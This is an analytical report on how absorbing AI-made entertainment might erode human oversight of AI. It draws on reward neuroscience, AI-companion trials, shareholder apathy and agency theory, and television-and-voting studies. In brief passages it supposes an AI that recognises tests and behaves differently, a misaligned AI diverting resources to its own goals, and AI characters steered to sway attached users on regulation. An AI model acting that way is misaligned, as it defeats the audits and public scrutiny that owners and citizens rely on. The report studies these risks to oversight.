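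Researchers can study liking in rats because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2008), a review, describes electrodes that make rats eat more voraciously without making them like the food any better. There is some evidence of the same split in people. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) cites an experiment in which cocaine users worked for infusions of the drug, and chose them over salt water, even when the dose was too low to feel.

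Some neuroscientists doubt that wanting and liking are separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes Edmund Rolls's theory that a single process, in which genes or learning mark something as a goal, produces both the effort to get it and the emotion on getting it. The paper calls the split "apparent" and connects wanting with a conditioned tendency to approach rewards. This disagreement makes little difference to the port owner. If the chime for a new episode sends her to the screen, her proposals stay unread whether the cause is a conditioned response or an oversensitive dopamine system.

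The owner may therefore stay captured as long as she keeps wanting more, even after adaptation has reduced her enjoyment. Oversight depends on her attention, and she can keep giving that attention to a serial she no longer thinks is very good.

### People who could stimulate their own brains

The most extreme examples of wanting come from patients with electrodes in their brains. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* recounts how Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, experimented on a 24-year-old man known as B-19 to try to change his sexual orientation. For limited periods, Heath let him press a button to stimulate his own brain. In one three-hour session he pressed it 1,200 times, or once every nine seconds, and he protested whenever Heath took the device away. Heath wrote that the man reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and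 sexual arousal.

*Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* questions whether B-19 felt much pleasure. Heath never quoted him as exclaiming that it felt nice, and the stimulation made him want sex but never replaced it. He would have behaved much the same if the electrode had only made him want to press the button again. The case is poor evidence either way. B-19 was in police custody when he agreed to take part, and he had a history of depression and drug abuse. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of lacking controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data".

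*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. According to passages quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to make it stronger. Over two years she had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. In the clinic she described erotic feelings mixed with anxiety and extreme thirst, so she too may have wanted the stimulation more than she liked it.

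At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. She evidently understood that she had a problem and tried to put the temptation out of reach, a remedy that some of Yudkowsky's first readers recommended. That works only if whoever holds the device can refuse to return it. Staff would find it hard to refuse the port owner, and the system that makes the serial takes orders from her.

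Portenoy and colleagues concluded from a single patient with chronic pain that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. But doctors tend to write up the patients who surprise them, so those who don't overuse their stimulators are less likely to be reported. An electrode also bypasses the senses, whereas a serial has to be seen, heard and understood, which leaves more chances for satiation or boredom to interrupt the pleasure.

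### Trials of AI companions

Researchers have recently begun to measure how the appeal of AI company changes over weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and this hardly changed during the trial. People who used a more expressive voice talked for longer than those who used text, but still averaged only 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

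Most participants used the chatbot about as much as the researchers had asked, which suggests that its appeal was not growing. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after accounting for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so their troubles may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. The trial also had no comparison group without AI.

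Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tracked appeal more directly. They adjusted the internal activity of an open AI model, Llama 3.1, to make it warmer and more personal, or colder and more formal, by measured amounts. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging it was from 0 to 100.

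In the first conversation, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones. By the twentieth, their lead had fallen to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. The adaptation model predicts both changes. If the lead shrank by a constant fraction each session, it shrank by about 5 per cent. To keep its original lead, a warm version would have had to improve by a little over half a point per session. After a year of weekday sessions, it would need about fourteen times its original advantage to keep the same lead.

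People liked the moderately warm versions of the AI best and were put off by the warmest, so more warmth alone could not have given it a stronger hold on them. Giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations didn't make it more engaging either. This counts somewhat against the idea that tailoring is what would make AI-made pleasures irresistible, but remembering a few chats is a modest kind of tailoring, and nobody trained the model to find out what kept each person interested.

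Participants grew more attached even as their enjoyment declined. Each week Kirk and colleagues asked them how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Their sadness increased by about 2 points a week, and by more with the warmer versions, even though they felt less and less understood. Those who had talked to a warm version also expressed more interest in having AI companions in future. Kirk and colleagues interpret the pattern as people wanting the conversations more while liking them less.

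The adaptation model explains part of this more simply, without a separate system for wanting. In that model, people who have got used to something enjoy it less and would miss it more. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations. Users have also protested when companies withdrew a chatbot model they were fond of. Either way, the attachment would make the port owner's serial harder to give up.

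Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and their wanting had gone up or down. Wanting rose while liking fell for 23 per cent of them, but random changes would put about a quarter of people in each group. The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When the warm version also discussed personal matters instead of politics, it was one more for every 11.

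Enjoyment doesn't always fall. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows up a five-week 2024 trial of AI use for social and emotional purposes. One group in that trial grew both more satisfied and more attached, and neither group reported becoming more dependent. In the trials by Fang and Kirk, researchers set the daily routine, so neither trial could test whether people left to themselves would neglect their work. Both trials also used conversation, which people may tire of sooner than a story that always stops at an exciting moment.

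A year is a better test of lasting appeal than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them replied to a follow-up about a year later. A quarter of those who replied, 108 people, had stopped using chatbots. The share of the original group who had stopped could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply was still using chatbots, to 72 per cent, if they had all stopped. Because the survey covered only active users, it is also weak evidence of how the service would affect newcomers. Still, most of those who replied were using chatbots a year later, which would have been hard to predict from four weeks of declining ratings.

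Averages like these combine very different histories. In interviews for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), one person said they first asked for a cookie recipe, and their use then "snowballed" until several AI systems were sharing their "emotional workload". Another had once been intensely involved with an AI companion but now thought of it as "a little zoo that lives in my computer" and looked in on it occasionally. Others lost interest once the trouble that had led them to AI was over. A port owner who came to look in on her serial only occasionally would have plenty of time for forty proposals a day.

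## Shareholders who own companies but do not direct them

Millions of people own shares in companies whose proposals they have never read, and nobody had to amuse them first.

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that most shareholders in joint-stock companies took no trouble over the business and contentedly accepted whatever dividend the directors chose to pay. The directors were managing other people's money, so he did not expect them to guard it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners watching their own. He concluded that negligence and waste must always prevail in such companies. But Ma and Shleifer point out in *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (2025) that investors have usually got their money back, often with a handsome return. Smith was right that the owners paid little attention, but their inattention has cost them less than he expected.

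### How much control the owners gave up

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the largest American companies no longer had dominant owners. Their figures came from *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), a paper in which Means examined who had the power to choose each company's board of directors. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest shareholder held 0.34 per cent of the shares and the top twenty together held 2.7 per cent. No director or officer held as much as 0.1 per cent.

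A small shareholder in such a company could ignore the election of directors, vote in person with almost no effect, or sign a proxy giving his vote to a committee that the managers had picked. The managers could therefore virtually choose their own successors, and the shareholder played "the part of the rubber stamp". Means judged that managers controlled 44 per cent of the 200 largest companies outside finance, and that these companies had 58 per cent of the group's wealth. Owners did occasionally revolt. The managers of the Childs restaurant chain made themselves unpopular, reportedly by trying to turn their customers into vegetarians, and a group of shareholders removed them.

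Means admitted that many of his classifications were careful guesses. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, note that only 21 of the roughly 88 companies he listed as management-controlled met his direct test, that no shareholder had 20 per cent of the votes. He presumed that managers controlled some of the others, and counted the rest because their main shareholders were companies run by managers.

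Later researchers reached very different totals, partly because they disagreed about what counts as control. A federal study of the 200 largest companies in 1938 found that only 31 per cent had no centre of control. The economist Robert Gordon reviewed the same evidence and pointed out that many of the supposed controlling groups were several families or companies that together held a minority stake. He thought small, compact groups controlled probably less than a third of the companies through their shares. Robert Larner found that 169 of the 200 largest companies had no controlling owner in 1963.

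More recently, Clifford Holderness found that 96 per cent of a sample of American public companies had a shareholder who owned at least 5 per cent of the shares. But the sample included smaller companies, which tend to have shareholders with larger stakes. Among the twenty most valuable American companies in 1995, sixteen had no shareholder with 10 per cent or more. Cheffins and Bank conclude that American owners never gave up control completely, but that Berle and Means's description is still a sound starting point. The description fits other countries less well. Ma and Shleifer write that large companies in most of the world usually have a controlling shareholder.

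### Agency cost

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, set out what owners lose by putting someone else in charge. When a principal hires an agent and lets the agent make some of the decisions, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The resulting *agency cost* has three parts:

$$\text{agency cost} = \text{monitoring costs} + \text{bonding costs} + \text{residual loss}$$

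Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent, for example through budget limits. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, as when managers hire an auditor to vouch for their accounts. The residual loss is the harm the principal still suffers because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for the principal.

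Suppose a firm's owners spend $4 million a year on monitoring, its managers spend $1 million on bonding, and the remaining bad decisions cost the owners $20 million. The agency cost is the total, $25 million. If another $4 million of monitoring would prevent $10 million of the losses from bad decisions, the owners should pay for it. If a further $4 million would prevent only $1 million more, they should accept the remaining $10 million loss, because the extra monitoring would cost more than it saved.

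For the port owner, the main monitoring cost is her own time. An hour spent reading proposals used to mean missing ordinary television, but now it means missing the best entertainment she has ever had. She may therefore read less as the serial improves, even if she weighs her options sensibly and could switch it off whenever she liked. The residual loss will grow as she reads less.

### Why small shareholders don't study the proposals

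Suppose a teacher owns 100 shares, worth $50 each, in a company with 100 million shares. His holding is worth $5,000 and the company is worth $5 billion. The shareholders are about to vote on a proposal, and the right decision will raise the company's value by 1 per cent, or $50 million. The teacher's part of that gain is $50, and he would need an hour to study the proposal.

If his vote were certain to decide the matter, he would earn $50 for his hour. But he has one vote in a million for every 100 shares he owns, and other people will almost certainly settle the result without him. If *p* is the chance that his vote is decisive, his expected gain from getting it right is

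$$p \times \$50$$

Even if *p* were as high as one in 10,000, this would be half a cent. Ignoring the vote is *rational apathy*, and it would be rational even if he had nothing more enjoyable to do.

Suppose a million people each own 100 shares, and each spends an hour studying the proposal. If their time is worth $30 an hour, they use $30 million worth of time on a decision worth $50 million. One person could do the same reading for $30 and tell the others how to vote. The shareholders need somebody to read the proposal, but almost none of them has a reason to be that person. An investor with 5 per cent of the shares would have a reason, because she would gain $2.5 million and might well swing the vote.

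### How shareholders vote now

American turnout fits this arithmetic. Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes, reports in *ProxyPulse* that individual investors voted only 28 per cent of their shares in 2025. Institutions, such as pension and investment funds, owned 71 per cent of all shares and voted 76.6 per cent of theirs. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reports that individuals voted 2 billion more shares in 2026 than in the previous season. But they also owned 6 billion more, so their voting rate rose only slightly.

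Institutions have larger holdings, but the people who run them may have little reason to study each vote. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list and charges investors a low fee. Suppose one fund owns 8 per cent of the teacher's company. A 1 per cent rise in the company's value would earn the fund's investors $4 million. If the firm that manages the fund charges 0.05 per cent a year, it would collect an extra $2,000 a year. Competing funds that own the same companies would gain too, even if their managers never studied the votes.

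Fund managers have mostly voted anyway. Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, has called voting every share almost "an unwritten rule". A manager with thousands of ballots to complete and little to gain from any of them can buy recommendations from a *proxy adviser*, a firm that studies the proposals for many clients. The best known are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

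Vote results tend to match the advisers' recommendations. In *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), a review by the law firm Cooley, shareholders' proposals on corporate governance averaged 41 per cent support when ISS backed them and 17 per cent when it opposed them. Social proposals averaged 34 and 10 per cent respectively. Funds could produce these gaps by copying ISS automatically, or by reading the proposals and agreeing with ISS about which were good. Cooley warns that the figures show only a correlation.

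Individual shareholders can now vote automatically too. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, describes programmes that let them give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends at every future meeting. SEC staff cleared the first programme, Exxon Mobil's, in September 2025, and a year later cleared a Tesla version that any company may copy. Companies do not have to offer a standing instruction to vote against the board.

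Goldman Sachs also has a programme that lets shareholders give standing instructions to vote as the board recommends. In 2025 about a third of the votes cast at the bank opposed $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives, while the holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote. If they had all given standing instructions, the opposition would have fallen from a third of the vote to a quarter without anyone changing their mind about the bonuses. Shareholders in the programme can still change individual votes or leave, but those who enrol and then stop checking what the board recommends have abdicated rather than delegated. Few companies used such programmes in the 2026 voting season.

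Some fund investors have also gained a say in how their fund votes. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reports that 507,000 investors had joined Vanguard's programme by July 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier. They choose a general voting policy rather than voting on each proposal. Even though these investors were engaged enough to join, 66 per cent of their choices, weighted by assets, deferred to someone else: 38 per cent to company boards and 28 per cent to the fund.

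SEC guidance issued in December 2026 makes it easier for fund managers to stop deciding how to vote as well. With the client's informed consent, they may agree not to vote, or to copy the proportions in which other shareholders vote. Copying is attractive because it leaves the result to shareholders who may have studied the proposal. But if those shareholders are following ISS or a standing instruction, copying adds votes to a decision that few people have examined.

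The American government has been trying to reduce the influence of proxy advisers. In December 2025, the president issued an executive order directing regulators to scrutinise them. In EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026), Atkins complains that a few firms have gained outsized influence over companies without owning shares, and urges fund managers not to rely too much on any single source of advice. The Justice Department has also withdrawn a 1987 letter in which it said it would not take action against ISS, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*.

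A fund manager who drops the proxy advisers still has thousands of ballots to complete, and an AI system that can read every company's filings is an obvious replacement. It could also cut the teacher's hour of study to a few seconds and vote according to his priorities. But he would have no more reason to spend an hour checking the AI's judgment than he had to spend an hour studying the proposal. If many funds used the same AI model, it might become as influential as ISS is now, and one error could affect votes at hundreds of companies.

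### What protects inattentive owners

Shareholders have been able to ignore their companies because other people do some of the checking. Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that such organisations survive partly because the people who approve and monitor decisions are not the ones who propose them and carry them out. In a company, managers propose decisions and a board approves them. At the port company, the AI system proposes and carries out everything, so the owner is the only separate check. Once she stops reading, she needs other checks like those that protect shareholders.

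Audits are the easiest of these to copy. An auditor compares the accounts with bank statements, invoices and the goods in the warehouse. The port owner could likewise pay people to inspect her cranes and count containers, and have outside specialists test the AI. Unlike accounts, however, an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently.

Disclosure rules make companies publish their results, and only a few people need to read them. An analyst who finds a problem can sell the shares, and everybody else can take the falling price as a warning. Jensen and Meckling expected monitoring to become the work of such analysts. A government could publish its AI's proposals and their results for journalists and rival parties to examine. The port owner could publish hers too, but few outsiders would gain anything by finding a mistake in them unless she offered a reward.

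A small shareholder's vote has almost no influence, but in a takeover a buyer can acquire enough shares to replace bad managers and profit from the improvement. Ma and Shleifer report that 143 of the 500 largest American industrial companies lost their independence in the takeover boom of the 1980s. Nobody can take over the port company unless its owner agrees to sell. A competing AI supplier could offer to run the ports better, but the owner would have to read the offer. When a public is in charge, citizens can't sell their votes to someone who would use them more carefully.

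Directors also have legal duties to the company and its shareholders, and can be sued for breaching them. Ma and Shleifer explain why performance pay alone would not be enough. A manager who wastes $1 of company money on a grander office may get only a few cents' worth of pleasure from it, so even a small shareholding can deter him. It would not deter him from stealing the dollar, because he would gain all of it. A misaligned AI that diverted resources to its own goals would be more like the thief. Courts cannot imprison an AI, but they can hold its developer or the company's officers responsible.

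These legal protections matter a great deal to inattentive shareholders. Where the law is weak, Ma and Shleifer write, insiders regularly take outside investors' money, and companies with many small owners cannot last. People can't assume that ignoring AI systems will be equally safe before comparable law covers those systems.

The right to sell protects a shareholder who dislikes what the managers are doing but can't stop them. The port owner could switch to another AI system if a good one existed and her staff could run the ports during the change. A public that had handed most of its government to one system would find it much harder to switch.

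Shareholders can also spread their money across many companies. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, someone with equal amounts in 500 companies lost 0.2 per cent of their savings on it. Jensen and Meckling judged that investors in general have by and large not been disappointed, but many individual companies have ruined their shareholders. The good average record therefore gives little reassurance to someone who depends on a single AI system.

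A few large shareholders do pay attention, and the small ones benefit. In 1929 a Rockefeller with 14.5 per cent of one company's shares forced out its leader, Colonel Stewart, after a public fight for votes. Large investors now often get their way without a vote. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026) cites Barclays figures showing that activist investors won 41 of 45 board seats through settlements in the first quarter of that year. The port owner has no larger shareholder to rely on. Insurers or large firms with a lot to lose from a government's AI might protect the public as large shareholders protect small ones, though they would look after their own interests first.

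### Small owners and sole owners

The shareholders in these cases withdrew from oversight because their stakes were small, not because they were absorbed in something pleasant. This makes them a better model for a public, whose members also have small stakes, than for a sole ruler.

Rational apathy does not excuse the port owner, because her decision is final. Suppose her company is also worth $5 billion, and one proposal in 10,000 contains a mistake that would cost her $50 million. If she would always find the mistake by reading the proposal for an hour, each hour of reading saves her $5,000 on average. Most people would gladly work for that rate, but it is a millionth of her fortune, and she may prefer to spend the hour on her serial.

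A secure position may weaken even a strong incentive, as it seemed to do for the golfing chief executives. Ma and Shleifer cite research on large American companies in which performance mostly improved as managers owned more of the shares, but seemed to decline when they owned so many that nobody could challenge them. The port owner can set up audits and hire people to question the system. But unlike a small shareholder who never reads an audit, she can also cancel the audits and dismiss the people when they interrupt her.

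## Entertained publics as overseers of AI policy

The teacher who ignores his 100 shares also has a vote in national elections, and rational apathy applies there too. Voters were therefore inattentive overseers long before AI-made entertainment existed. Better entertainment weakens their oversight only if it makes them even less attentive, or slower to react when someone else raises the alarm.

In a democracy, voters are the ultimate principals of AI policy because legislators and regulators act on their behalf and need their support, directly or indirectly, to stay in office. But voters don't direct AI systems themselves. They elect a legislature, the legislature passes a law, an agency enforces it against a company, and the company changes its system. This can take years, and the result may differ a lot from what voters wanted.

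Public attention can affect policy faster because officials try to predict it. A legislator who expects voters to punish her for a bad AI law may oppose it before most of them have heard of it. Residents who fill a planning meeting may stop a data centre before an election. The port owner has to refuse a proposal to stop it, whereas a public sometimes only has to seem likely to refuse, provided officials believe that voters would notice.

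### Bread, circuses and mild despotism

Rome's emperors took meaningful elections away from the people in about the early first century. About a century later, the satirist Juvenal complained that a people who had once handed out military commands and high offices now wanted only bread and circuses. As with the last Merovingian kings, the amusements are weak evidence of what caused the loss of power.

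Alexis de Tocqueville, a French politician who studied American democracy, described a milder danger in 1840. He imagined citizens absorbed in small private pleasures, under a government that looked after their needs, managed their affairs and spared them the trouble of thinking. They would still elect their guardians, feel reassured that they had chosen them, and go back to depending on them. In this report's terms, such citizens would have abdicated even though they kept their formal authority.

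In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the rulers keep people content with casual sex, films that audiences can feel as well as watch, and a drug called soma. The American critic Neil Postman argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that Huxley was a better guide to the age of television than George Orwell. Postman wrote that Huxley feared nobody would want to read books, whereas Orwell feared people who would ban them.

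These writers combine several effects that need separate evidence. Entertainment might leave people less informed about politics, less active in it, or more content with whoever governs them. Uninformed voters can still remove a government, though they may remove the wrong one, while well-informed people who are content may see no reason to remove any.

### Less knowledge

Researchers could measure these effects because television reached some American cities more than ten years before others. The Second World War delayed new stations, and the government then stopped issuing licences from 1948 to 1952. In *Television and Voter Turnout*, Gentzkow (2006) used these delays to compare counties that got television early with similar counties that got it late.

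In a survey before the 1952 election, 26 per cent of people who planned to vote could name the candidate they would support for the House of Representatives. After adjusting for income, education and other differences, Gentzkow found that people in counties with television were about 25 percentage points less likely to name their candidate. He found no such gap for candidates for senator or governor. People in television counties were also 11 points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper, and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio.

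Early television contained very little news. Two of the three national networks kept their evening news to fifteen minutes until 1963, and local stations usually had half an hour, including twenty minutes of sport and weather. People who switched to television therefore learned less about local races than they had from other media. Much of AI policy is at least as obscure as a House race in 1952. A voter could easily know what the president thinks about AI but not that a state committee is about to vote on who pays when an AI system causes harm.

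Prior points out in *News vs. Entertainment* that broadcasters used to show news in a solid block at dinner time, so people who had turned on the television to relax often watched it anyway. Cable channels and the internet later gave them something else to watch at that hour, which made the news easier to avoid. To measure the effect, he surveyed 2,358 Americans in 2002, asked them to rank types of programme, and interviewed 1,650 of them again a year later.

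A taste for entertainment made little difference to political knowledge among people with neither cable nor home internet access. Among people with both, those who liked news best knew about 27 per cent more than those who disliked it, even after Prior accounted for what they had known a year before. The gap between the most and least educated people was only about 9 per cent.

The 27 per cent gap is between two small groups, the 5 per cent of people who ranked news first and the 3 per cent who said they disliked it. Half had no strong feelings about news. When Prior repeated the analysis with older surveys, cable again widened the knowledge gap but the internet did not. Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen still describe the general claim as disputed in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, which covers 18 democracies.

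If Prior is right, entertainment made for one person would remove most of the remaining accidental exposure to politics. The port owner's serial has no news bulletin between episodes. Its makers could add one, but a viewer who disliked it would presumably ask them to remove it, and a system that learns from her reactions might remove it without her asking.

As media choice grew in America, people who liked news learned more about politics, while people who preferred entertainment learned less. Average political knowledge therefore hardly changed, but knowledge became concentrated in fewer people.

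### Less participation

Television also reduced voting, at least in years without a presidential race. Gentzkow estimates that by 1970 it had lowered turnout outside the South in those years by 5.6 percentage points, half the decline since the 1950s. His estimate for presidential years was 3.1 points, about a quarter of the decline, but in his main analysis that effect could have been due to chance. Other reasonable versions of his calculation put the non-presidential effect anywhere from 4.1 to 9.5 points, and he urges great caution about its size.

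The loss of local news explains these results better than distraction does. If good programmes had kept people at home, presidential turnout should have fallen about as much as off-year turnout. The off-year effect was also larger where a station's audience was spread across many House districts, so that the station could not cover each race well. Gentzkow cites other research in which radio raised turnout, and some evidence that Fox News did too. A new medium can therefore bring people into politics if it provides enough political coverage and doesn't replace a source that provided more.

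More media choice raised turnout among people who liked news most and lowered it among those who liked it least. In Prior's estimates, cable and internet access together raised the chance of voting in the 2002 House elections from about 65 to 82 per cent for people who ranked news among their three favourite kinds of programme. For people who were indifferent to news or disliked it, the chance fell from about 69 to 64 per cent. These figures are based on self-reports, which tend to overstate voting.

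Italy provides the clearest test of pure entertainment. In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi assembled a private television network, Mediaset, which showed soap operas, cartoons, quizzes and films, and had no news programmes until 1991. About half the population could get a good signal by 1985, and almost everyone could by the end of 1990. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017) compared similar towns that had stronger or weaker signals in 1985 because of hills and other geography.

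People who grew up with a stronger signal before age 10 did worse on numeracy and literacy tests as adults. With a signal one standard deviation stronger, they were also about 13 percentage points less likely to say they were interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. Yet turnout was no lower in towns that got Mediaset early. The estimated effect on turnout was slightly positive in all six national elections from 1994 to 2013, though it was clearly different from zero only in 2013.

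How people voted did change. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party did about 0.85 percentage points better for the same increase in signal, and its advantage lasted through five elections. In 2013 these towns gave extra support instead to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party led by a former comedian with little ideologically in common with Berlusconi. The effect on Berlusconi's vote came from two age groups, the ones that watched the most television. It was about 8 points among people who had been under 10 in 1985 and about 10 points among those who had been 55 or older.

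Durante and colleagues found little sign that early viewers were grateful to Berlusconi or thought better of him. They attribute the effect on those who had watched as children to weaker skills and less interest in public life, which made simple political messages more appealing. Older viewers had become attached to the channels. When Mediaset introduced news that favoured Berlusconi, these viewers were 17 percentage points more likely than others of their age to make it their main news source.

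The Italian results are worrying for oversight because turnout would not have revealed the problem. Voters kept coming to the polls, but some were less able to judge what politicians told them. The results also suggest how a company could turn an entertained audience into a political one. An AI company might provide only companionship and stories for ten years, then let its characters discuss a bill to regulate the company. Its most attached users would be the easiest to persuade, even if nobody had planned this when the service began.

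### More contentment

People who watch a lot of entertainment may also become happier with their government. During the Cold War, most East Germans could watch West German television, but hills and distance kept the signal from reaching much of the area around Dresden. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used secret surveys of 3,564 mostly young East Germans from the winter of 1988–89. In the Dresden district, 64 per cent of respondents never watched West German television, while in the other districts 65 per cent watched it every day.

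Kern and Hainmueller found that watching West German television raised East Germans' agreement with statements in support of the regime by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. Many Western politicians and scholars had expected the broadcasts to turn East Germans against communism. Watching raised satisfaction with leisure more, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, so they conclude that television increased support for the regime mainly by making dull lives more bearable. Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would have missed the increase in support, probably because people who disliked the regime were keener to watch.

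Applications to leave the country give the same impression. In a comparison of only 16 counties within the Dresden district, those without West German television had about 6 applications a year for every 1,000 residents, compared with 2.8 in those with at least some reception. Officials in one town claimed that every application had been withdrawn after residents put up an illegal satellite dish, but the officials were asking the government to let the town keep the dish.

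East Germany's rulers once sent youth squads to tear down aerials that pointed west, but in August 1988 they legalized satellite dishes for almost everyone. A government that wanted less scrutiny of its AI policy could similarly make AI entertainment cheap, without censoring anything.

But the contentment did not save the regime, which began to collapse within a year of the survey. A gain of a fifth of a point was too small to make up for everything else that was wrong. East Germans also could not vote their rulers out, so escaping into television was a sensible use of time for many of them, whereas voters who can change their government have more reason to stay dissatisfied.

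Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether people want political information when they can get it. They gave some of 1,800 university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to tools for getting around internet censorship. Although the tools gave students an easy way to check on their government, nearly half never used them, and almost none of those who did spent time on the foreign news sites that China blocks.

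A second group also received modest rewards for visiting the news sites over four months. These students kept reading after the rewards ended, and about 23 per cent of those new to uncensored internet later paid to keep their access. They became more sceptical of the government and less satisfied with its performance. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how useful the news would be. Fear seems unlikely to explain their earlier lack of interest, since small rewards were enough to get them reading.

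This is among the more hopeful results for anyone worried about an entertained public, because a brief intervention restored people's attention and the effect lasted. The same approach may not work everywhere. Before the 2005 election for governor of Virginia, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan gave randomly chosen people free subscriptions to one of two newspapers. They found no effect on what people knew or whether they voted, although there was some evidence of higher turnout the following year. The students had more to gain than the Virginians, because they were getting news that nobody around them was allowed to publish.

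### What Americans thought of AI in 2026

Americans were still wary of AI in 2026. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace about right and 2 per cent thought it too slow. YouGov (2026) found that most Democrats, Republicans and independents, and most people in every age group, thought AI was advancing too quickly. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 per cent of voters also doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

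These polls measure opinions, which take seconds to give, rather than attention. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without knowing of any bill that would slow it down. The best recent measure of attention is AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a survey of 1,036 adults in the summer of 2026. It found that 41 per cent followed elections and politics closely, down from 52 per cent in the summer of 2024, although 2024 was a presidential election year. Sixty per cent followed inflation and the cost of living closely. The pollsters did not include AI among the topics.

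People seem to pay most attention to AI when it affects their bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, ahead of the 21 per cent who named job losses. In the same poll, 37 per cent would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23 per cent would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill. A large bill gives each household a reason to find out what is going on, but households would not be billed for a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems, even though that transfer might matter far more.

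Before the November 2026 midterm elections, data centres had become one of the most potent AI issues, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Wealthy AI investors and executives had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. Voters who wanted slower AI progress had no obvious party to choose. In an April Fox News poll (2026), 51 per cent of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI and 46 per cent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

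A large majority can lose on AI policy if few of its members choose a candidate based on the issue. Suppose 65 of every 100 voters want AI to slow down, but only 3 would change their vote over it. If AI investors pay for advertisements about crime or taxes that win over 4 other voters, a candidate who sides with the investors loses 3 votes and gains 4. To prevail, the majority needs a few more members who care enough to switch, and these are the people whom absorbing entertainment would be most likely to distract from the issue.

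Voters also agree more about the pace of AI than about who should control it. In another Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters wanted careful development. When asked who should oversee the technology, 28 per cent chose the industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. An official who wanted to do nothing could point out that most of these voters wanted someone else to oversee AI.

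### Worry alongside heavy use

People have become more worried about AI while using it more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) puts daily personal use at 14 per cent of American adults in April 2025 and 21 per cent that November. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that use had risen while opinions of AI had worsened.

Heavy users of AI are less negative about it than other people, but many still have a low opinion of it. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March, 34 per cent of heavy users gave a negative answer about AI, compared with 47 per cent of light users and 46 per cent of non-users. People who dislike AI probably use it less, so the difference doesn't show that using AI makes people less negative about it. Adults under 30 were the most negative age group, at 53 per cent, although young people have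 been among the keenest users of AI companions.

So people can use AI heavily and still worry about it, at least for now. But they mostly use it to find information or do work, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that only 1 in 10 adults used chatbots for emotional support. No large group of adults yet spends its evenings with anything like the port owner's serial. The polls therefore can't show whether people would stay worried if AI became their main source of pleasure.

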